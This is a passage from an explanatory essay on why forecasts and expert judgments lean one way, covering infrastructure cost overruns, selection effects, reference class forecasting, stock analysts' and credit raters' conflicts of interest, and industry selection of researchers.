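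It is often impossible to tell these causes apart from forecast errors alone. The 2023 draft by Kay and colleagues cites work by Elliott and others showing that it is hard to distinguish, with standard tests, an irrational forecaster from one who is penalized more for missing in one direction than the other. It helps to look at when the lean changes. Errors that come from a rule should shrink once an analyst allows for later changes in policy, as CBO's did when customs duties were excluded. A lean that comes from unequal penalties should change when the penalties change. Neither a rule nor unequal penalties obviously explains why Republican and Democratic forecasters in the same industry, under the same laws, would diverge when a Republican becomes president.

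## Promoters' forecasts for large projects

A new railway usually goes ahead only if its forecast looks good enough, whereas an economy will grow or shrink whatever a finance ministry has forecast. The railway's forecast often comes from its promoter (the city, agency or company that wants to build it), which has an interest in estimating low costs and high passenger numbers.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, finished between 1927 and 1998. It uses the estimate that officials had when they decided to build, and adjusts for inflation. In all, 86% of the projects cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. The paper finds no improvement in the estimates over 70 years, although the year of the decision was known for only 111 projects.

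| Average cost overrun | 2002 study | 2026 database |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 39% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 26% (bridges), 36% (tunnels) |
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% |

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) reports newer figures from a database of 11,011 projects of 23 types. The average overruns for rail and roads are somewhat lower than in 2002, but this is not good evidence that forecasting has improved, because the projects are different. About half of all projects in the database overran, but this share isn't comparable with the 86% for transport, because nearly half the database consists of IT projects. Average overruns range from 1% for solar farms to 233% for nuclear waste storage, with the Olympics at 157%.

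Forecasts of use have a similar record for rail but not for roads. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013; first published in 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic in the opening year for 27 rail and 183 road projects. On average, rail traffic was 51.4% below the forecast, or 39.5% below with two unusual German projects included. Road traffic was 9.5% above the forecast on average, but half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20%. Neither kind of forecast improved over 30 years. Conversable Economist's *infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) summarizes a later study of 2,062 public investments, which found that benefits fell short of forecasts on average in every category, including roads.

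Errors in cost and traffic forecasts compound each other. Suppose a promoter expects a railway to cost $1 billion and bring benefits worth $1.5 billion. If it overruns its budget by 45% and attracts half the expected passengers, it costs $1.45 billion and brings benefits worth $0.75 billion, assuming benefits are proportional to passengers. The ratio of benefits to cost falls from 1.5 to about 0.5.

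### Error, optimism or deception

Forecasters can make honest technical errors because their data are poor or the ground turns out to be softer than they thought. Such errors should go in both directions and shrink as methods improve. Road traffic forecasts miss widely but fairly evenly in both directions, while cost estimates and rail traffic forecasts miss mostly in one.

Optimism bias is a tendency to sincerely expect things to go better than they do. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced it to the "inside view", in which people forecast from the details of their own plan and ignore how similar plans turned out. He once worked on a school curriculum in Israel with a team whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried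 on anyway and took eight years. If optimism bias is at work, forecasts should be too favorable even where nobody gains from the error, though the error should shrink if forecasters learn from past results.

Strategic misrepresentation means that forecasters knowingly bias their numbers to win approval for a project. If this explains the errors, the bias should last as long as it helps projects win approval, and it should be strongest where projects compete for money. In the United States, cities compete for limited federal grants for rail and other transit, while most highway money is distributed by formula. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors suggest that this difference may explain why rail forecasts are worse than road forecasts.

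In their cost study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying fit the data best. They found it implausible that a whole profession could stay sincerely optimistic for 70 years without learning from its mistakes. But that reasoning holds only if lessons pass from one project to the next. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2026), in *Do projects learn across space and time?*, found no sustained improvement in Olympic cost overruns between 1960 and 2024, which they attribute to how the Games are organized. A new temporary committee in a new city runs each Games and then disbands. A city building its first metro may be in much the same position, so a bias that persists for decades doesn't have to be deliberate. Forecasters can also ignore a record they know about, as Kahneman's team did.

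The best direct evidence of deception comes from Martin Wachs, who interviewed officials, consultants and planners about American transit projects in the 1980s. In case after case, they told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimate and raised its passenger forecast for a local politician who wanted it built. Some forecasters said they kept cost estimates low to protect the public, because they believed contractors would spend whatever the budget allowed. Wachs had only a small number of cases, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

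The traffic study offers broader but weaker evidence. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected stated reasons for forecast errors in 234 projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common reason for rail but not a leading one for roads. The reasons came from both project managers and researchers, and the data do not fully separate the two, so some may be researchers' suspicions rather than admissions. Some promoters clearly slant their forecasts, but it is much less clear how much of the average overrun this explains.

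### How honest forecasts can produce overruns

Flyvbjerg and his coauthors rejected honest error as an explanation for biased forecasts because honest errors should average out to zero. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that honest errors do average out across all forecast projects, but not across the ones that go ahead.

Suppose a government is considering six equally useful roads. Three will cost $90 million and three will cost $110 million. The estimates are honest but imprecise. In each group, one estimate is $20 million too low, one is exact and one is $20 million too high.

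| Road | Estimate ($ million) | Actual cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 90 |
| C | 110 | 90 |
| D | 90 | 110 |
| E | 110 | 110 |
| F | 130 | 110 |

The estimates and the actual costs both add up to $600 million, so the forecasts are unbiased. Now let the government build whichever roads look cheapest:

| Roads built | Total estimate | Total actual cost | Overrun | Average actual cost |
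|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 29% | 90 |
| A, B, D | 250 | 290 | 16% | 97 |
| All but F | 470 | 490 | 4% | 98 |
| All six | 600 | 600 | 0% | 100 |

A road is more likely to look cheap and be chosen if its estimate is too low, so the chosen roads overrun on average. If the government builds only A, B and D, nobody finds out that C and F would have cost less than their estimates. The average overrun grows as the government chooses a smaller share of the roads. Choosing by estimate still saves money, because A, B and D cost an average of $97 million each, compared with $100 million for roads picked at random.

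Eliasson and Fosgerau prove in general that even if forecast payoffs equal actual payoffs on average across all candidate projects, they are too high on average among the projects that go ahead, as long as the forecasts have some influence on which projects are chosen. The selection is among projects, not researchers or funders, and the overestimate can arise even if nobody has an interest in the result.

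To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors to create "forecasts", and picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast on average. When it was 50%, the average overrun was about 30%. Average overruns in 21 published studies ranged from zero to 50%, so project choice alone could produce most of that range.

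The simulation does not show that choosing projects by their forecasts caused the errors observed in real projects. The simulated government ranked projects strictly by their forecasts, but Eliasson and Fosgerau acknowledge that some studies of real governments found that benefit-cost ratios had little or no influence on which projects went ahead. They reply that cost almost always matters because money is scarce, and that promoters drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. They claim to have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument for deception, but accept that deception may also occur.

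The contrast between rail and roads could also come from either slanted forecasts or the selection of projects whose estimates happened to be low. Fiercer competition for rail money gives promoters more reason to slant their forecasts, but it also makes project selection stricter, which increases overruns even when forecasts are honest. Norway later brought in outside reviewers to check early cost estimates, and overruns fell sharply. Reviewers can catch slanted or optimistic estimates, but they can also make estimates more precise, so fewer projects are chosen because their estimates are low by chance.

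### Which estimate should count

Other critics say that much of the overrun comes from how researchers measure it. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) argues that the evidence for the "planning fallacy", Kahneman's term for this kind of optimism, rests on methodological artifacts. The paper attributes overruns more to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting, and notes that estimators can also be too pessimistic.

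One of their objections is that planners deliberately change a project between the first estimate and the opening, so the final cost may be for a different project from the one estimated. Los Angeles, for example, added safer crossings, fences and better sidewalks to its Blue Line light rail after the original estimate. Flyvbjerg answers that the baseline should be the estimate officials had when they decided, because it shows whether their decision was informed. He and his coauthors also argue that promoters often leave out safety features and geological risks at first, because a cheaper project is more likely to win approval, and then add them gradually.

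The size of a measured cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in a national plan. Estimates rose by 28% on average for projects that moved from early to late planning, but final costs were only 7% above the estimates at the formal go-ahead. Costs changed little for most projects, and a minority with very large increases pulled up the average.

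Swedish estimates are nearly right by the time of the formal go-ahead. But Eliasson reports that the government almost never cancels a project once it is in the plan, even if its cost rises sharply. The real decision therefore comes years before the official one and rests on a much worse estimate. These findings support both Love's point that late estimates are fairly accurate and Flyvbjerg's point that decision makers rely on bad ones. The early commitment also gives people who want a project a reason to keep its first estimate low.

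The critics also object to the sample, because the 2002 study included whatever projects had usable data rather than a random selection. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors admitted this but expected it to make overruns look smaller, because well-run projects keep better records and embarrassed managers withhold theirs. In support, they cited data from Sweden's national auditor on a set of road projects that had overrun by more than the roads in their sample. The sample could also be biased the other way, because some of the data came from earlier research, including the book *Great Planning Disasters*, and people who write about projects tend to pick the ones that went wrong.

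### Correcting a forecast by the record of similar projects

Reference class forecasting replaces the inside view with the record of similar projects. The forecaster first picks a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to be relevant, then works out how far those projects strayed from their forecasts and adjusts the new forecast accordingly.

Suppose half of the comparable projects overran by no more than 25%, and 80% overran by no more than 60%. A project that its promoter estimates at $100 million would then need a budget of $125 million for an even chance of staying within it, or $160 million for an 80% chance. The added amount is called an uplift. Percentiles are safer than averages for setting it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimate that, for most types of project, the largest overruns follow a distribution with no finite mean, so one new extreme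 overrun can shift the average of a whole class.

Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003, after a Treasury review of 50 such projects found that capital costs had overrun by an average of 38%. Adding that average to a £100 million estimate would give £138 million. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 British transport projects approved after the change and found an average overrun of 5%.

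The drop from 38% to 5% probably overstates what the method achieved, because the earlier figure comes from a different set of projects and covers large public procurement in general. Park compared the British projects with 68 American ones that did not use the method, and these overran by just 8%. American budgets include a larger safety margin, since they are set to give a 70% chance of staying within budget, compared with 50% for British ones. After adjusting for this, Park found that British projects did about 12 percentage points better. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not at the 5% level for roads alone, which made up most of the sample.

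Individual forecasts also remained very uncertain. The British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, a wider spread than the American ones. An uplift can bring the average error close to zero by making budgets bigger, but it doesn't help anyone predict which project will go wrong.

*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 articles and found mixed but mostly favorable evidence for the method. One study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, for instance, found that the method would have screened out some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building.

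If every project gets the same uplift, their ranking doesn't change. In the example of the six roads, the government would still build A, B and D if it added 16% to each estimate. The combined budget for those three would be right, at $290 million, but the estimates for all six roads would total $696 million when they would cost $600 million. An uplift based on finished projects corrects for the way governments chose those projects, so it is too large for the average candidate. Different uplifts for rail and roads can improve the choice between them if the gap in their past errors persists.

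It is also unclear how well the method works when promoters bias their forecasts on purpose. Kahneman told Park that it should help, as long as independent agencies do the checking. Flyvbjerg expected less from it where politics is the main problem, because promoters who want a project approved have little reason to use an unbiased method. They may also bias their estimates further once they know someone will add an uplift. For such cases, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend independent review of forecasts and an end to national grants that cities can spend only on one kind of project, such as rail. A city that had to choose between a road and a railway would have more reason to want accurate forecasts for both.

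## Stock analysts and credit rating agencies

Stock analysts and credit rating agencies publish dated judgments on thousands of companies, and earnings, share prices and defaults later show how good many of them were. Metro passenger forecasts are harder to study because a city may build only one metro in a generation and its forecast takes years to check. The rules on who pays for analysts' and agencies' judgments have also changed. Such a change can serve as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but that lets them compare cases with and without some influence.

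### Why optimism pays

Many stock analysts work for banks and brokers. They forecast companies' earnings and advise investors to buy, hold or sell shares. Their employers can earn more from optimistic advice than from accurate advice.

Much of the reward comes from investment banking. A company selling shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), pays a bank, the lead underwriter, to set the price and find buyers. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) cites surveys in which about 75% of executives said that a bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key to their choice of underwriter. Analysts who helped win such business could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who did not. A Morgan Stanley memo from the period described a policy that "we do not make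 negative or controversial comments about our clients".

Analysts also depend on companies' managers for information, and managers can stop talking to an analyst who advises investors to sell. Trading commissions are another incentive for optimism, because any investor can act on advice to buy, while advice to sell is mainly useful to people who already own the shares.

Analysts have a reason to protect their reputation for accuracy, because a yearly poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions also affects their pay. But only two of the poll's four categories, stock picking and earnings estimates, directly reward accuracy. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik followed analysts' moves between employers. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move up to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones also did better.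 For analysts who covered companies that their employer had underwritten, career moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

### Advice on a bank's own clients

Michaely and Womack studied 391 US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 new "buy" recommendations in the first year, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts elsewhere. Only three recommendations were to sell, and none of those came from an underwriter. The table shows the average return on the stocks that analysts recommended buying, compared with stocks of similar-sized companies:

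| | Lead underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Over a year, stocks recommended by their own underwriters' analysts did worse than those recommended by other analysts, by about 18 percentage points, or 16 after controlling for company size, timing and industry. Underwriters examine a company closely before selling its shares, so their analysts could have known more than outsiders, but if that had been the main difference, their recommendations should have done better. The evidence for the gap is somewhat weaker than its size suggests. With the controls, the gap is only just statistically significant, and the calculation for the raw gap treats the stocks' returns as independent, although stocks in the same industry tend to rise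 and fall together.

At 12 of 14 banks, the stocks that analysts recommended did better when another bank had underwritten them, so the gap does not come from a few banks with poor analysts. If each bank's recommendations had been equally likely to do better with its own clients or with other companies, 12 or more of the 14 banks would have done better with other companies less than 1% of the time.

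Prices rose less when the underwriters' advice came out, so investors seem to have partly discounted it, although the difference could be due to chance. If they had discounted it fully, the two groups of stocks should have performed about equally well afterward.

### Honest analysts can produce the same pattern

Underwriters could do worse on their own clients' stocks without their analysts knowingly giving bad advice. A company may choose the bank that honestly values it most highly, and that valuation will tend to be too high, just as roads chosen for their low cost estimates tend to go over budget. Analysts may also become attached to the valuation they helped produce before the offering, and so sincerely see a bargain when the price falls.

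Michaely and Womack sent a summary of their findings to 31 investment professionals and asked whether conflict of interest or honest selection was the more convincing explanation. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. Those 10 bankers answered against their own interest, but all the respondents were interpreting someone else's results rather than describing their own conduct.

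Selection can also make analysts as a group look too optimistic. In *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage* (1997), Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien found that analysts tend to start covering companies they like and drop those they dislike. Suppose five analysts honestly expect a company to earn $0.80, $0.90, $1.00, $1.10 and $1.20 a share, and it earns $1.00. If the two most pessimistic analysts drop the company, the remaining forecasts average $1.10, which is 10% too high even though nobody has changed a forecast.

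A conflict of interest may still be part of why an analyst drops a company. An analyst whose "sell" recommendation would annoy a client can avoid the problem by publishing nothing. Selective coverage explains how honest forecasts can produce a biased average, but it does not rule out pressure on the analysts who stay silent.

A later paper by McNichols, O'Brien and Hsiou-Wei Lin, *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships* (2005), examined how quickly analysts changed their recommendations. Analysts whose employers had banking ties to a company were slower to downgrade it and faster to upgrade it from "hold". This looks more like reluctance to publish bad news than a difference in starting opinions, but an analyst who sincerely thought better of the company could also need more bad news before downgrading it.

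### A biased forecast can be as accurate as an unbiased one

Evidence on earnings forecasts is less damaging to affiliated analysts, those whose employers do banking business with the company. Michaely and Womack cite a 1995 study by Dugar and Nathan in which such analysts were more optimistic than others but equally accurate on average. A later study by Dechow, Hutton and Sloan found that their earnings estimates were significantly more optimistic. Both findings can be true, because a forecast's typical error combines its bias with its random error:

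typical error = √(bias² + random error²)

Suppose an affiliated analyst overestimates earnings by 3 cents a share on average, with a random error of 4 cents. The typical error is √(9 + 16), or 5 cents. An independent analyst with no bias but a random error of 5 cents is equally accurate. An investor who knows about the bias can subtract 3 cents from the affiliated analyst's forecast, which reduces its typical error to 4 cents and makes it more accurate than the independent analyst's.

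Many investors appear to correct for analysts' conflicts of interest. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, used data on how much of each employer's revenue came from investment banking and from brokerage. Analysts with larger conflicts gave more favorable recommendations, but prices and trading volumes responded as if investors had allowed for this, even during the stock bubble of the late 1990s. A stock's performance in the year after an analyst revised a recommendation was unrelated to the size of the analyst's conflict.

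Agrawal and Chen's findings are more reassuring than Michaely and Womack's. One possible reason is that Michaely and Womack studied newly public companies, about which investors had little other information, while Agrawal and Chen looked at stock recommendations more broadly.

Investors' experience also seems to matter. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* examines the stocks that analysts call their best ideas. Top picks are more likely than ordinary "buy" recommendations to be for investment banking clients' stocks, but they are also better investments on average. Institutional investors could tell good top picks from bad ones, while individual investors could not. The average market response can therefore look sensible even if some investors take the advice at face value.

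### What changed after the 2003 settlement

In 2003, US regulators settled cases against ten large investment banks over conflicts between their research and banking businesses. Two more banks joined the settlement in 2004. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short?*, investigators had found that analysts' pay was often tied to their willingness to play down risks while recommending new stocks. The settlement restricted contact between analysts and bankers, and stock exchange rules from the same period had similar aims.

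Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after new rules on analysts' conflicts of interest, optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common but less informative. By itself, this is weak evidence that the rules worked. Share prices had recently crashed, which could have made all analysts more cautious. Many brokers also switched from a five-level rating scale to a three-level one, so a "buy" did not necessarily mean the same thing as before.

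Comparing affiliated and unaffiliated analysts avoids the first problem because both worked in the same market. After the reforms, affiliated analysts were no longer more likely to issue optimistic recommendations, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. This suggests that the rules reduced the conflict's influence without eliminating it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the research and also linked the settlement and related rules to better recommendations.

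Another test may come soon, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed on December 5, 2025, to end the remaining restrictions, subject to court approval (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). These included a communications firewall between analysts and bankers (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks*, 2025). The banks argued that a 2015 industry rule on the same conflicts had made the restrictions unnecessary.

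If affiliated analysts at these banks become more optimistic than those at brokers outside the settlement, that would be evidence that the firewall had still been limiting their optimism. But the 2015 rule remains in force, so finding no change would not show that restrictions are unnecessary.

### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, from AAA for the safest down to D for default. Investors who buy bonds pay for the ratings under the investor-paid model, while the company that sells the bonds pays under the issuer-paid model. An issuer wants a high rating because it can borrow at a lower interest rate, and it can switch to another agency if one is too strict.

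Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to estimate how charging issuers affects ratings. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

The logic is easiest to see with invented numbers, where a higher score means a safer bond:

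| | Moody's | S&P | S&P minus Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Moody's charges issuers | 8.2 | 8.0 | −0.2 |
| Both charge issuers | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0 |

S&P's average rating falls after it starts charging issuers, but Moody's average falls further, perhaps because the economy has weakened. The fall at S&P is therefore not evidence that charging issuers made it stricter. The gap between the two averages changes by 0.2, which is the estimated effect of the change in who pays, provided that the two agencies' ratings would otherwise have moved in parallel.

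While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate lowered a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving its issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose lower credit quality gave their issuers more to gain from a better rating.

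This is stronger evidence of influence than a simple comparison of two agencies. Both agencies rated the same bonds, so differences between bonds cannot explain the result. A permanent difference between the agencies cannot explain it either, because the gap closed when S&P changed its fees. The main remaining doubt is whether something else at S&P changed at about the same time.

The higher ratings were not necessarily biased. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that issuers share more private information with agencies they pay. Higher ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults. S&P's earlier ratings may therefore have been too low because it had less information.

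Better information would not obviously raise ratings on average, since some of what an agency learns should be bad news. It could if S&P had previously given companies lower ratings because they were hard to assess. The increases were concentrated among weaker bonds, which fits both better information and a conflict of interest, because these issuers had more to gain from a high rating and their private information may also have mattered more. A conflict of interest more easily explains why the increases were linked to higher fees. Payment probably raised S&P's ratings, but it may also have made them more accurate.

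Investors who pay for credit ratings may also want a risky, high-yielding bond to be rated highly, because regulations often require institutions to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P to companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had important investments. The paper reports that better information at Moody's does not explain the difference.

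### Adjustments to a rating model

Agencies had more room for judgment when they rated collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on them in layers called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top one can be safe even if some of the loans are not. An agency's model estimates how much of the CDO qualifies for a AAA rating. The larger that share, the more of the CDO its creators can sell at a high price.

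*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the output of one leading agency's model with the ratings the agency gave 916 CDOs. The agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its model did. A 2009 draft reports that 84% of the adjustments were upward and that the average adjustment added 12.1% of the CDO to the AAA tranche. The AAA share rose from 42.6% to 69.4% for the fifth of CDOs with the smallest share under the model, and hardly changed from about 85% for the fifth with the largest.

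An analyst can have good reasons to override a model, for example when a CDO has insurance or an experienced manager. Griffin and Tang found that such features did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades by July 2009, which suggests that the agency was not adding useful knowledge. Some of these CDOs probably contained riskier loans, but a AAA rating is supposed to mean the same level of safety whatever is in the pool.

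The adjustments alone do not show that the agency wanted to please issuers, but evidence about competition makes that more plausible. A CDO's creators could use the agency's software to see its likely rating in advance, and could go to another agency if the two sides disagreed. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when their competitor used more lenient assumptions. This is consistent with agencies competing for issuers' business, although an agency might also have learned something from its competitor's methods.

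### Rating analysts and the president's party

Interests other than payment can also affect a rating. In *Partisan Professionals*, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2019) matched 557 analysts at Moody's, S&P and Fitch to voter registration records, then compared analysts of different parties who were rating the same company in the same quarter. Analysts at the same agency share its rating, so the comparison is in effect between agencies. The regressions therefore adjust for how strict or lenient each agency was in each quarter.

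Credit analysts who did not belong to the president's party lowered ratings by 0.0134 notches more per quarter than other analysts did. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BB to BB−. Over a four-year term, the difference adds up to 0.21 notches, or about one extra one-notch downgrade for every five companies. As with partisan macroeconomic forecasters, the gap depends on who is president and is not a fixed difference between Democrats and Republicans.

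The 2016 election was a sharper test because its result was a surprise. Before it, Democratic and Republican analysts had been adjusting ratings at about the same rate. In November, the Democrats' adjustments shifted downward relative to the Republicans' by nearly 0.02 notches. The overall partisan effect was stronger among analysts who voted often, and absent for companies whose business depends little on the state of the economy. This suggests the analysts disagreed about how the president's policies would affect the economy. Since the effect appears among analysts rating the same company, it cannot come from partisans choosing different companies to cover.

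The study does not establish which party's analysts were more accurate. Analysts with no party affiliation behaved more like the Democrats, but that does not show the Democrats were right. The gap was mostly insignificant under Democratic presidents, so much of the evidence comes from years with a Republican president.

Share prices fell about as much after a downgrade whether or not the analyst belonged to the president's party. Investors can look up which bank underwrote a stock and discount that bank's advice, but they usually can't find out how a rating analyst votes.

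## Whether interests change results or only select who produces them

Standard and Poor's raised its ratings after it began charging the companies it rated, which suggests that payment changed an existing agency's judgments. Most author effects have no such event behind them. If funded studies of a drug look better than independent ones, the gap can arise in at least four ways:

- The funder's interest influences researchers, who change what they find or report.
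- The funder selects researchers whose methods already tend to give favorable results, or questions whose answers are likely to suit it.
- Researchers, sponsors or journals publish the favorable results and leave out others.
- The findings come first (reverse causation). A favorable result attracts the funder or changes the researcher's own views.

Interests can change experts' results and select which experts produce them at the same time. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, describes how these effects might combine in American trials. A lawyer who hires a psychologist as an expert witness may sway the psychologist's judgment. Psychologists may also turn down work from the side they disagree with, and lawyers may hire experts who already share their view or put only the favorable ones on the witness stand.

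A funder can benefit as much from choosing which question gets studied as from choosing who studies it. The tobacco industry supported a noted asbestos researcher, according to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018). Asbestos does cause cancer, so such research can be sound and important and still draw attention away from cigarettes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this "industrial distraction". Social media researchers largely depend on the platforms for data, as *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) points out, so a platform could also favor some researchers without funding them, by giving them access.

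Interested parties can also filter results after publication by passing on to policymakers only the honestly conducted studies that suit them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* calls this "selective sharing". It is easier when policymakers hear directly from few scientists.

### Honest estimates that average too high

Suppose 400 honest researchers each estimate the same quantity, and their estimates form a bell curve around the truth. A company then supports the 100 researchers with the highest estimates. Those estimates average 1.27 standard deviations above the truth (the height of the curve at the cutoff, 0.318, divided by 0.25), and the other 300 average 0.42 below it. A meta-regression would show an author effect of 1.69 standard deviations, even though the company's support changed none of the estimates.

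If the same 100 people repeat their studies, the average result will depend on why their first estimates differed. If the estimates differed only by luck, the repeats will average the true value. If they differed because of lasting differences in method, the average will again be 1.27 too high. If luck and method each account for half the variance, it will be about 0.64 too high.

The average of all 400 original estimates is still correct, but the literature becomes biased when the company pays for more studies from the people it chose. Suppose the differences last, and each funded researcher publishes three new studies while each of the others publishes one. Half of the 600 new studies are then funded, and the average of all 600 is 0.42 standard deviations too high. Selection also made Eliasson and Fosgerau's honest road forecasts wrong on average, but there the government chose projects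 rather than people.

### Heart drugs and industrial selection

In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats because they believed this would prevent heart attacks. In 1989, a large randomized trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. The drugs may have killed tens or hundreds of thousands of people. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that drug companies shaped this mistaken consensus mainly by choosing whom to fund.

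Cardiologists had disagreed about methods from the start. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether drugs suppressed arrhythmias, which took days or weeks. Companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. These researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure became the default even for colleagues without industry money.

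Morganroth had favored this method before he worked with industry, so the funding did not give him that view. Companies also selected against Winkle, canceling his contracts when he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. This history fits selection well, but a single disaster can't show how common selection is.

To check whether selection alone could mislead a scientific community, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers whose methods and judgment do not respond to funding. The researchers compare two options: giving no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving the drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher's method has a lasting error, because researchers may count different outcomes as a success. The apparent success rates therefore vary from researcher to researcher in a bell curve around the true ones. The simulation then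 repeats these steps:

1. Each researcher tests whichever option they think is better, in 50 to 100 trials.
2. Researchers update their beliefs from their own results and those of colleagues in their network.
3. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug appear to succeed more than 48% of the time.
4. With a probability of 2%, a researcher leaves and a newcomer copies the method of someone else. Researchers who run more trials are proportionally more likely to be copied.

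If the company pays for 100 trials on top of the 75 a researcher would normally run, the researcher supplies more of the evidence that colleagues see and also becomes 175/75, or about 2.3, times as likely to train the next newcomer.

The simulated researchers settled on the better option less often when their methods differed more, even without a company. Company funding made this worse, and 100 extra trials did more harm than 20. The company had nobody to select if everyone used the same method.

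Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this model knows every researcher's bias in advance, which no real funder could. In their own model, the company starts out ignorant and learns from the results of the scientists it funds. The company could still keep 100 scientists from agreeing on the truth, as long as it tried scientists at random often enough. If it never did, it would commit too early to some who had merely been lucky.

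More diverse methods again made the company's task easier. In this model, scientists confirm the true hypothesis 55% of the time on average. If that rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across scientists, about 16% of them get the wrong answer more often than the right one. If the standard deviation is 10 points, about 31% do, so the company has more scientists to choose from.

Both models assume that methods differ in lasting ways. If results differed only by luck, a funder could not learn from them whom to support. The models show that selection can mislead an honest community, but they do not measure how much of any real sponsorship effect comes from selection.

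### Research designs that separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, a study has to hold the people or the object constant while the interest changes, or establish which came first.

| Design | What it can rule out | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same object, different funders | The funder chose a better product | The funder chose sympathetic researchers |
| Random assignment to a side | Selection of researchers, reverse causation | The experiment may not resemble real work |
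| Change in who pays the same people | Lasting differences between people | Something else changed at the same time |
| Views measured before the research | Findings changed the views | Views and methods have a common cause |
| Researchers who change employer | Lasting differences between people | They moved because their views had changed |

The clearest evidence that interests change results comes from forensic psychology. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large puts the average prosecution score above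 about 80% of the defense scores. The experimenters assigned the sides, so neither selection nor reverse causation can explain the gap.

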